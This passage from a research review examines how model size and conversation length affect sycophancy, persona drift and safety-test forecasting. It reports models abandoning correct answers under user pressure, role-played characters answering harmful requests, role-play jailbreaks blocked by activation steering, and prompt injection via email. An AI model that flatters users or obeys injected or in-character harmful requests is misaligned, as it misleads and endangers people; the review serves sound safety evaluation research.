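In the two generations that have two models each, doubling the parameters raised resistance scores by 3.8 and 5.6. But at 4B, the newer model scored 6.7 lower than the older one, a bigger difference than either doubling made. The older 4B model nearly matched the 7B one. Liu and colleagues describe resistance as growing with the logarithm of size, but this holds only loosely across generations. Their measure also covers just one word of one reply, so it may not predict how long a model keeps resisting.

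Other comparisons hold size fixed and find large effects of training. On ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-V3 gave up 53% of its correct answers after one objection, while its thinking version, R1, gave up 1.4%. QwQ-32B, a thinking model from the makers of Qwen, gave up 1.7%, against 15% for Qwen2.5 32B. In the debates in SYCON-Bench, R1 held its position for 4.85 turns and V3 for 4.16. But thinking models don't always give in less. Huang and Cai found that, after post-training, the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B abandoned its answers less than the base model did, while the Think version abandoned them more.

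They also traced much of the behaviour to the training data. When the developers of OLMo 3 7B introduced text containing instructions midway through pretraining, the extra chance of abandoning an answer under pressure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. In Apertus 8B, this extra chance stayed low until instruction tuning. Across 29 training histories, post-training typically raised or lowered it by 0.11.

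Small size can also limit what training achieves. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. The larger versions then rejected the absurd sums almost every time, whatever the user thought, but the 8B version began to agree with all of them. Wei and colleagues suspect that the 8B version could not tell true claims from false ones and so could not learn from the examples.

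Sycophancy has persisted as models have improved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Doubt that looks like agreement

A model may drop a correct answer because it doubts itself too readily, not because it favours the user's view. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested whether models could tell valid causal claims from invalid ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims on the easiest level. On counterfactual questions, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, declining to decide. Another table in the paper lists only 15% of its answers as over-hedged, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% figure. Chang suggests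 that safety training rewards habitual refusal, but says that the data cannot confirm this.

Chang then told each model that its answer was probably wrong and asked it to think again, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy before | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
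| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |

Most of these models hardly changed their answers when the user argued for the flawed reasoning, so their reversals here look more like uncertainty than deference to the user. The ranking doesn't follow capability either, since GPT-3.5, the oldest model, abandoned fewer correct answers than GPT-4 Turbo and finished with the highest accuracy. The models' sizes are unpublished, so the table cannot show an effect of size.

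Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar split in eleven frontier models. How the models ranked for sycophancy when a user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to how they ranked when the user only questioned their answer. A larger model could therefore appear more sycophantic than a smaller one in one test and less sycophantic in another, even if the tests differed only in how the user worded the objection.

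### A model with no room to give way

A model that agrees with nearly everything from the start can look resistant to a persistent user because its agreement rate has little room to rise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) describes this effect in a test that asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half were fake, but GPT-4.1 judged 92.5% of all the reviews genuine, while OpenAI's thinking model o3 judged 50.5% genuine. When the user contradicted the models, these figures rose by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for o3. But GPT-4.1's figure could have risen by only 7.5 points, so its rise was more than half of the possible increase, while o3's was less than a quarter.

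The count of correct answers lost has a similar flaw, since it depends on how many answers a model got right at first. GPT-4.1 and o3 gave up similar shares of their correct answers, 23% and 24%. As a share of all trials, the losses were 13% and 18%, which makes GPT-4.1 look firmer, but it was right at first only 56% of the time, against 73.5% for o3.

Jittham looked for the same effect across all six models and found only a weak correlation of −0.16, which depended mainly on GPT-4.1. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. When there are two possible answers, the fall in accuracy must equal the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. For GPT-4.1 that difference is 10.5 points, but the reported fall is 3.5, and the figures for the other five models fail the same check. The study therefore illustrates the problem but is less useful for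 measuring it.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, separate initial agreement from sensitivity to pressure. They gave nine open models, from 3B to 70B, eight versions of the same situation, some of which added a plea for reassurance or a claim that everyone else agreed. Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which the model sided with the user in only one. A model that always or never sides with the user scores zero. On requests for personal advice, models often sided with the user in nearly every version, so a low score could mean steady flattery. Some models sided with the user steadily, while others did so only moderately often at first but changed sides more between versions. A trend in side changes across model sizes is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often each model agreed at the start.

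### Size and number of turns together

No study yet varies both model size and the number of turns well enough to show a true reversal. Showing one would require testing several sizes of one model family, trained the same way, and reporting each model's results separately at each number of turns.

| Study | Sizes within a family | Turns of pressure | Results by number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
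| Wei and colleagues | 8B to 540B | 1 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B to 72B, in three families | 1 | No |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 0.5B to 14B, in two families | 1 | No |
| Hong and colleagues | 7B to 72B, in two families | Up to 5 | Averages only |
| Tang and colleagues | None | Up to 25 | Yes |

SYCON-Bench comes closest to showing the effect of size, but it reports averages. An average of 2.4 turns could describe a model that always fails at about the same point, or one that fails at once in half the conversations and never in the rest. The two models' failure rates would follow very different curves over a conversation, and only one of those curves might cross a larger model's. *SPINE* measures four commercial models at five checkpoints, but they aren't a series of sizes. Their ranking is the same at every checkpoint, for both false premises and stereotypes.

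*SPINE* has one result that looks like pattern (b), with the small model firmer in short conversations and the large one firmer in long ones. After removing the questions that a model got wrong from the start, Olmo 3 7B Instruct had given in on 32% of false premises by turn 5, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, which is presumably much larger. By turn 25, Olmo had given in on 84% and Claude on 73%. But Olmo could see only the ten most recent turns, while Claude saw the whole conversation. Olmo's figures also cover only the 63 questions it answered correctly at first, which were probably the easier ones, and Claude judged its own replies.

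## Do larger models drift further from their assigned character?

A model's behaviour can also change over a conversation in which nobody argues with it. A model told to tutor only by asking questions may start giving direct answers, or an ordinary assistant may start describing a childhood it never had. Researchers call it persona drift when a model's style or character moves away from its assigned or default one during a conversation. The claim that larger models drift more rests mainly on one 2024 study. The study's evidence is weaker than its headline claim, and a later study that did assign characters found the opposite.

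### Thirty-six personal questions

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model discuss 36 questions from a psychology experiment on creating closeness between people. The questions begin with the ideal dinner guest and move on to treasured memories, friendship and the speaker's mother. The researchers ran 20 conversations with each of nine models. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the models answered 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in their context. The questionnaires cover 40 traits, including extraversion and love of money.

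The table shows how many traits changed significantly among the 17 that the paper groups under interpersonal relationships and among the 23 that cover personality, motivation and emotion.

| Model | All traits (40) | Relationships (17) | Everything else (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33 | 15 | 18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13 | 1 | 12 |
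| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen2 72B | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 13 | 22 |

In all three open families, the smallest model changed on the fewest traits, but almost all of the difference comes from the relationship traits. On the other 23, the number of traits that changed barely depends on model size, and in Qwen2 the larger model changed on one fewer. Six of the relationship traits concern how good a friend the partner is. After 36 questions chosen to create closeness, a change in those scores may be a sensible response to the conversation rather than a loss of character.

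Choi and colleagues also conclude that size matters more than model family, but their counts don't clearly support this. Llama 3.1 70B changed on ten more traits than Qwen2 72B, which is about the same size, while Qwen2 72B changed on only four more than Qwen2 7B. *Stick to your Role!* (2024), which measured the values models express while playing characters, also found differences between families, with Mixtral and Qwen more stable than Llama 2.

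### Stable because it never took up a character

The conversations suggest another explanation for the small models' stability. Two of the ten main topics in the small models' replies were about being an AI. In a typical reply, the model said it was a digital being with no personal experiences. The medium and large models invented human lives instead. Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in the large group, described building sandcastles with its siblings and trying out for the school play.

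Choi and colleagues argue that these inventions cause the drift, because the model later treats them as facts about itself. That is plausible, but it means that the small models drifted less partly because they invented little about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the small models explained concepts as an AI instead of joining in. A model that answers every personal question by explaining that it is an AI adds little to the context that could change its questionnaire answers.

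The models in this comparison had no assigned character. They were only instructed to share their thoughts with a partner, which the large models arguably did better than the small ones. The first questionnaire also came after 12 questions, so a model that invented a human life for itself in its first answer and kept to it would count as stable.

The statistical test may also favour small models. It checks whether a score changed by more than chance would explain, which is harder to show when answers vary more. For example, the test will probably detect an average rise of 0.2 points if all 20 conversations give similar scores, but miss it if the scores vary widely. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models gave less variable answers when personality questions were put to them in 250 different orders. The same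 average change could therefore be statistically significant more often in a large model.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues assigned characters to only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which they chose because both had drifted a lot. GPT-4o changed on 38 traits with an outgoing, goal-oriented character and 34 with an emotionally sensitive one, compared with 35 without a character. Llama changed on 24 traits with the outgoing character and 30 with the sensitive one, compared with 33 without a character. (The paper's text swaps the two Llama results.) Llama may have changed on fewer traits partly because the sample was smaller, with only 10 conversations for each kind of character. The experiment included no small model, so it cannot show whether larger models drift further from an assigned character.

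Questionnaires may also miss drift that a reader would notice. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' self-ratings rose by at most 0.2 points on average between turns 6 and 18, while outside ratings of how strongly the models expressed the most intense characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

### Assigned characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on size because it tested small and large models from the same families: 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3, and 8B and 49B versions of Llama-Nemotron. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds.

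Half of the conversations were interviews with the character, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one. Another language model judged how well the replies fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether they avoided references to being an AI.

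Adherence to every character declined, and it declined faster under ordinary requests than in interviews, even after the researchers controlled for differences in length. Larger models declined less between the first and last rounds, which fits pattern (c), an unequal decline. The effect of size held in a regression that controlled for model family and character, though even the largest models declined significantly. A low starting point is unlikely to explain the larger models' smaller decline, because they presumably played the characters better to begin with and so had more room to fall.

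As the characters faded, the models' replies became more like those of the same models with no character assigned, not more erratic. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. This return to the default made the models safer, because early on, models playing a character answered more harmful requests than ordinary assistants did. At the start, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. A large model that stays in character longer could therefore stay unsafe longer if the character is dangerous.

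### Answers with and without a history

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether a conversation makes a model's answers more consistent. They asked models to rate themselves from 1 to 5 on personality statements, either separately with no history or in sequence with the earlier statements and ratings in context. They repeated this with many paraphrases and measured how much the rating for each statement varied.

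The history made ratings more variable in the 19 models under 50B and less variable in the four above that size. This change of sign is pattern (a), and it suggests that the larger models used their earlier ratings to stay consistent, while small differences in wording built up in the smaller models.

The evidence for the large models is limited because all four come from the Llama and Qwen families. The reported p-value, below 0.001, cannot come from comparing four models, since the test used can't give a two-sided value below 0.125 with only four pairs. It is presumably based on individual questions, so it shows a reliable effect in these four models but not in large models generally. The test compares results with and without a history, so it does not show what happens as the history grows. Variation between runs does not measure drift within a conversation, because a model could drift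 the same way every time. Reasoning before answering, which helped in the running-sum task, generally made the ratings more variable.

### Measuring drift inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built the measure in five steps:

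1. They had the model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, while answering 240 questions.
2. They kept the answers in which the model really played the part, and averaged the activations for each character.
3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self.
4. They subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the normal self. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.
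5. For any later reply, they averaged the activations and measured how far these lay along that direction.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average 5 and 2 when it responds as the normal assistant and 1 and 2 when it plays the characters. The differences are 4 and 0, so only the first activation matters. A reply with activations of 4 and 7 would be close to the normal assistant, and one with 2 and 7 would be further away.

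The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to their usual character when users wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or the nature of AI.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near its normal character. Confessions of distress, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Coding conversations are stable because they consist mostly of requests that suit an assistant. This drift depends more on content than on conversation length,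 although what a user writes at turn 15 also depends on the first 14 turns.

Position on the axis matters for safety. Replies far from the assistant end were more often followed by a harmful answer in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues also changed the position directly, with the rule

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the rule raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves any position above 5 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the rule prevented nearly 60% of harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the position helps cause the harmful behaviour. But the study cannot show an effect of size, because its three models come from three families.

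### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for drift using a real programming session in which a Claude model worked through 9,643 steps. They took snapshots of the session at 12 points and asked 23 models the same personal questions after each one, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" An assistant in its default style typically replies that it has no preferences. After reading part of the session, a model might name Python and praise it warmly.

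A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after an equal length of the real session, so it measures the effect of content with length held fixed. Seventeen of the 23 models had gaps of at least 0.30. The table covers companies with several models. The models are probably in order of size, but some companies do not publish parameter counts.

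| Company | Drift gap, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83; Sonnet 4.5: 0.63; Opus 4.1: −0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65; GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.43; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.38 |
| Mistral | Small: 0.27; Medium: 0.47; Large: 0.50 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15; Command A: 0.47 |
| NVIDIA | Nano 30B: 0.33; Super 49B: 0.25; Super 120B: 0.83 |

The gap shrinks with size in the first three companies and mostly grows in the last three. Some small gaps are misleading. Opus 4.1's gap was close to zero, but it was less assistant-like than Haiku in both conditions. It scored only 0.88 after the filler text, so it could not fall much further, and 0.93 after the real session, compared with Haiku's 1.40.

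Later models don't show a steady trend either. When Ding and colleagues extended the test in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none and Fable 5.1 was in between.

In a larger set of 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Coding tools replace the history with a summary when the context window fills up, but this didn't remove the drift. Across 169 such summaries, the average drift gap changed by only 0.03 points. The summaries shorten the context but keep an account of the work, so this again suggests that length is not the main cause.

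The size of the drift is uncertain. The main judge, a Claude model, gave an average gap of 0.165 points on the larger set, but scores from a panel of five judges differed even on whether the average was positive or negative. The judges' rankings of the models were more consistent, and all five gave Haiku and GPT-5.5 higher drift scores than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the main comparison, the non-Anthropic models were given a session written by Claude, so their scores partly reflect how readily they pick up another model's style.

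These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding conversations are stable, because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with personal questions. A model may stay in character while it fixes a bug and still answer a question about its tastes differently afterwards. The change was also narrow. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" barely drifted, and the models still described themselves as AI systems. The change caused practical problems with requests for a single command and no other text. After the real session, the Anthropic models often added explanations, and several other companies' models wrote much longer replies.

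### Where conversations between models end up

Choi and colleagues' conversations had no human participants, which may have affected the result. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. When both speakers were copies of one model, conversations that began alike moved towards an end state typical of that model.

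The paper's measure of separation between these end states is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and the researchers treat a value above one as a sign of separation. But the distance already includes both models' spreads, so the value can't fall below one. Two models with identical end states and equal spreads would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. The repeated runs are better evidence because they returned to similar end states.

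When two different models talked, they did not influence each other equally. Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Both are among their companies' smaller models, so size does not explain the difference.

These results are another reason to doubt Choi and colleagues' comparison. When two copies of a model talk, they reinforce each other's habits, so a large model might change more because its usual end state is further from its starting point. It might change less with a human partner.

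### Fading attention, imitation and weak characters

One proposed cause of drift is that attention to the first instruction fades. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token character description would get 10% of it in a 2,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token one. If this explanation is right, models of every size should drift more in longer conversations. It doesn't directly imply an effect of size, but a larger model that is better at finding relevant text should hold its character longer, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues found.

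If fading attention to the character description causes drift, repeating the description should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested this with four recent models playing students with ADHD over 28 turns. Repeating the full description at intervals reduced drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character, without the description, reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method reduced drift by 87%, using another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the target and write a specific correction. Fading attention therefore seems to be only part of the cause. However, the test may understate the importance of fading attention, because the repeated description stayed in the context for only one reply.

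Fading attention also can't easily explain the coding results, where real content caused more drift than filler of the same length. Imitation explains them better, since a model continues the style of the conversation so far, much as it continues a run of its own mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that a shuffled session, or one from an unrelated task, changed the replies about as much as the original did, which suggests that the model picks up a general style rather than particular facts.

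If models imitate what is in their context, and larger models are better at continuing patterns, then larger models should hold a character better when their earlier replies are in character and lose it faster when the conversation is full of something else. Tosato and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. The second has less support, since larger models in *Persistent Personas?* lost less of their character overall, although models of every size lost it faster when given ordinary requests.

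The remaining explanation is that post-training defines the assistant's character only weakly. It teaches a model how to help with tasks but covers less of what the assistant likes or how it should respond to grief, so the model fills the gaps with traits from the many characters in its training text. Lu and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which post-training moves a model towards the assistant character but holds it there only loosely. The explanation predicts drift in conversations about feelings and the nature of AI, and little drift in coding requests, which is what they found. It also predicts that drift depends more on the developer's training than on size, which fits the mixed results among models from the same company. Size could still affect how models drift, because a larger model can fill the gaps with a more detailed life story.

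Assigned characters can fade even when they are well defined. Models playing Lestat and HAL 9000 slid back towards the ordinary assistant. In that setting, the default character was strong enough to displace the assigned one. Training that strengthens the default might therefore keep an assistant steady in a conversation about grief, but make a tutor abandon its assigned teaching style sooner.

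## Can tests on small models predict the behaviour of frontier models?

A tester can check whether a frontier model stays in character, or keeps refusing harmful requests, after 128,000 tokens by running a conversation of that length on the model itself. Often, testers instead run it on smaller models, called proxy models, and extrapolate from the results. Developers also use proxy models to make decisions before the large model exists. Because the effect of context length sometimes changes with model size, these forecasts can be wrong in ways that tests on the small models don't reveal.

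### What proxies predict well

Proxies have a good record of forecasting how well a larger model will predict text. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately forecast the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts work because average NLL on new text falls smoothly as models and their training sets grow, so a curve fitted to a few small models usually also fits the large one. Developers use similar curves to choose the training data mix and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

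Training small models also helps to establish causes. If a researcher trains the same small model with and without extra mathematics in its data, the difference between the two is an effect of the mathematics, at least at that size. Comparisons of released models can't isolate causes in this way. For instance, newer models need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks, so the improvement could come from either the design or the data.

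Reasoning is harder to forecast because small models are so bad at it. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked models of several sizes during training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger models improved steadily, while the 1B model's accuracy fluctuated and fell overall. Someone with only the 1B model would have concluded that more training makes models worse at mathematics. Developers often respond by using proxies of up to 15B, although a single training run of even a 7B model can cost more than $50,000.

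Koh and colleagues kept the 1B model and changed the measure. A frontier model first solves each problem and writes out its reasoning. The small model then reads that reasoning, and the researchers record how unlikely it finds each token, which gives more information than whether it can produce the right answer itself. They also weight the tokens:

score = −ln p × w

Here p is the probability the small model gives the token, and w is a weight that rises with the frontier model's confidence in the token. The weights are meant to make steps of the argument count more than line breaks and numbering. If the small model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.3, they add 1.45 and 0.48 to the total.

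This measure fits both the small model's training in predicting text and the task the researchers care about. It can show progress long before the model gets any answers right. Across six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, the 1B model's score tracked the accuracy of 13B and 32B models, with average errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The score was a better predictor than accuracy, even when accuracy was measured on proxy models 7 to 13 times larger. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues used models of under 100 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a 1.2B model. They ordered 80.8% of the dataset pairs correctly, matching the best competing measure with about a hundredth of its computation.

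Safety testers have a harder problem than this, because the researchers' method required the 13B model to exist already. To convert a 1B score into a 13B accuracy, they fitted a curve to results from both models at many points in training, and checked it on points they had left out. They also applied one curve to 1B and 7B models trained on different data, and the errors stayed low. But the six tests use short problems, and none of them measures harmful behaviour. The warning about accuracy does carry over to safety testing: a small model's accuracy can point in the wrong direction even when a finer measure of the same model is right.

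### Why more proxies do not settle the matter

Even if fifty small models all lie on one smooth curve, a researcher may still not know whether the curve bends at larger sizes. König and colleagues therefore insist that a larger model must confirm any result from proxy models. In their account, anyone who says a scaling law exists is already claiming that the small models generalise.

Forecasts from small models have failed in several ways. Scaling laws fitted on one mix of training data stop holding when the mix changes. Conclusions about which dataset is best can flip when researchers vary other training settings. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot study it in smaller models. Similarly, methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a small subset of the questions fail for the best models, which are the ones testers most want to know about.

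The successful forecasts were more than luck, because they mostly concern average NLL after pretraining, which researchers have measured many times across a huge range of model sizes. Researchers have no comparable record for refusals in long conversations, and refusals also depend heavily on post-training, the stage where training recipes differ most.

A trend found in smaller models can reverse in larger ones, as happened with some tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Its organisers offered prizes from a $250,000 pool for tasks on which larger models do worse. They gave awards to eleven of more than eighty entries, which they tested on models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models from 1B to 540B parameters, the largest of which had about five times the training computation of any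 model in the original tests. As size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

The researchers suggest that each task contains a second, easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In one prize task, the model is told to treat a number as text and not to calculate, and is then asked for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1. On this explanation, a very small model can do neither task and guesses. A somewhat larger one has learned to add, so it does worse than guessing, and a still larger one may manage to follow the instruction. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and even the 540B model had not recovered on this task. On tasks where performance did rise again after falling, the largest model often still scored close to the smallest one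 or below it.

Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, which is more worrying for safety. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the Inverse Scaling Prize, reports this pattern for prompt injection, where the text a model is processing contains an instruction it should ignore, such as a request in an email to forward the whole inbox. A tester who used only small models from the improving part of that trend would have predicted that the next model would be safer.

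When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before the question, performance levelled off or rose at the largest model sizes on all four tasks where it had still been getting worse with size, and the 540B model improved on all four. This experiment tested the presence of context, not its length, but it suggests that a size trend measured without added context may not hold for the same task once context is added, even within the same model family.

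### An invented grid

Suppose a developer has a small, a medium and a large model, evenly spaced in size on a logarithmic scale, and measures how often each fails a safety test at three context lengths.

| Invented failure rates | 1K tokens | 16K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Medium model | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| Large model | 2% | 12% | 34% |

The small and medium models in the table do not predict the large model's failure rate at 128K tokens. The rate falls from 30% for the small model to 26% for the medium one, so another drop of the same size would give 22% for the large model. Assuming a constant ratio instead would give 22.5% (26% × 26/30). The large model's actual rate is 34%. The small and medium models also keep the same order at every length, which fits pattern (c), but with the large model included the order changes with length, which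 fits pattern (b).

Checking the forecast only at short lengths would have made things worse by giving the developer false confidence in the method. At 1K tokens, the same straight-line forecast is 2%, which is correct. The error grows with context length, and at 16K the forecast is 8% when the true figure is 12%.

Whether the two smaller models give any warning depends on how the developer measures the effect of context. Between 1K and 128K tokens, both gain 20 percentage points of failures, so by that measure context affects them equally and there is no trend to extrapolate. An alternative is log-odds, defined as

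log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the failure rate. For the small model this rises from −2.20 to −0.85, a change of 1.35. For the medium model it rises from −2.75 to −1.05, a change of 1.71. The odds of failure grew by a factor of 3.9 in one and 5.5 in the other, which suggests that sensitivity to context increases with size.

| Effect of going from 1K to 128K tokens | Small | Medium | Large |
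|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of failures added | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Share of successes kept | 78% | 79% | 67% |
| Factor by which failures multiply | 3.0 | 4.3 | 17 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.71 | 3.23 |

The same six numbers lead to three different conclusions about the two smaller models, depending on the measure. Context affects both models equally in points, affects the medium one very slightly less in successes kept, and affects the medium one more in log-odds. Log-odds have the advantage of giving the same answer whether one counts failures or successes. They also treat a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, which doubles the number of failures, as larger than a rise from 50% to 52%.

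Log-odds can show a developer that the large model needs testing, but in this example they don't predict its failure rate accurately enough to replace the test. If the rise in log-odds went up by another 0.36 in the large model, to 2.06, its failure rate would go from 2% to 14%. Simply adding 20 percentage points gives 22%, which happens to be closer to the true 34%.

Random noise can also easily hide the warning. With 200 independent trials in each cell, the standard error of the difference between 1.35 and 1.71 is about 0.44, which is larger than the difference itself. A difference of that size would need around 1,200 trials per cell to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance half the time, but many experiments on context length use a few hundred questions.

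Results from the large model at moderate lengths would help much more. Over the four doublings from 1K to 16K tokens, its failure rate rises by 10 points, the same as the small model's, but its odds of failure multiply by 6.7, compared with 2.25 for the small model. Extending the large model's log-odds trend over the three further doublings to 128K predicts a 36% failure rate, close to the true 34%, while extending its percentage-point trend predicts 19.5%. These numbers are invented, so the close match is not evidence about real models. Real models can also fail abruptly, as GLM 4.6 did between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Still, a tester with access to the large model and a limited budget should probably spend it on testing that model at shorter lengths before running small models at full length.

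### Competence that looks like safety

A larger model can get a better safety score because it behaves more safely, or because it is more capable and the score counts only tasks that the model completes. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in a test of models that plan actions for robots. In one example, the model is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer would follow the instruction, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. The model has to recognise the danger itself, and a program then checks whether the plan would work and whether it would cause harm.

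The researchers measured how often a model's plan works (F), how often it avoids danger whether or not it works (A), and how often it does both (S). They tested 18 open models from 3B to 671B parameters and five closed ones on 1,044 difficult tasks. To a close approximation,

S = F × A

For the open models, a tenfold increase in size raised F by 26.8 percentage points and A by only 4.5. S rose by 12.0 points, so a chart of safe completions against size would show steady progress, though almost all of it came from better planning. The table compares two Llama models, and its last two rows are estimates from the formula.

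| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan works (F) | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Plan avoids danger (A) | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Plan works and is safe | 0.2% | 27% |
| Plan works and is dangerous | 0.3% | 25% |

In the third row, the large model is over a hundred times better. If A had stayed at 41.4%, that row would still have reached 22%. In the fourth row, the large model is the more dangerous of the two, because a robot controlled by the small one can do very little, whether harmful or not. A test on small models would find hardly any dangerous plans that a robot could carry out.

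A model that can plan nearly every task may still produce many dangerous plans. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one for more than 28%. GPT-5 and a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both planned successfully over 99% of the time, but 81% of GPT-5's working plans were safe, compared with 57% of DeepSeek's. Zhang and colleagues note that three closed thinking models avoided danger at far higher rates than open thinking models or closed models without thinking, so neither reasoning nor a closed developer's training seems to be enough by itself to reach those rates.

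These figures have their own weaknesses. The size trend pools models from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of it, and A is hard to interpret for a model that almost never produces a working plan. The robot tasks are also short, although the study lengthened them by adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list the model could choose from. This reduced working plans by 21% and avoidance of danger by 17%. The combined score fell by 38%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether planning, avoidance of danger or both got worse.

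Long-context tests also mix a model's ability to carry out tasks with its willingness to comply with harmful requests. Suppose that at 128K tokens a small model can complete 10% of the tasks it attempts and agrees to 60% of harmful requests, while a large model can complete 90% and agrees to 20%. If the two rates are independent, the small model completes 6% of the harmful tasks and the large one 18%. The large model refuses twice as often but completes three times as many harmful tasks. A tester who counted completed harmful tasks would blame the large model's safety training, while one who counted refusals would think it the safer model to release. Both counts are useful, which is a reason to publish them together, along with a score on harmless tasks of the same length. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly argues against merging capability and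 robust behaviour into one safety score.

### Size is a poor label for current models

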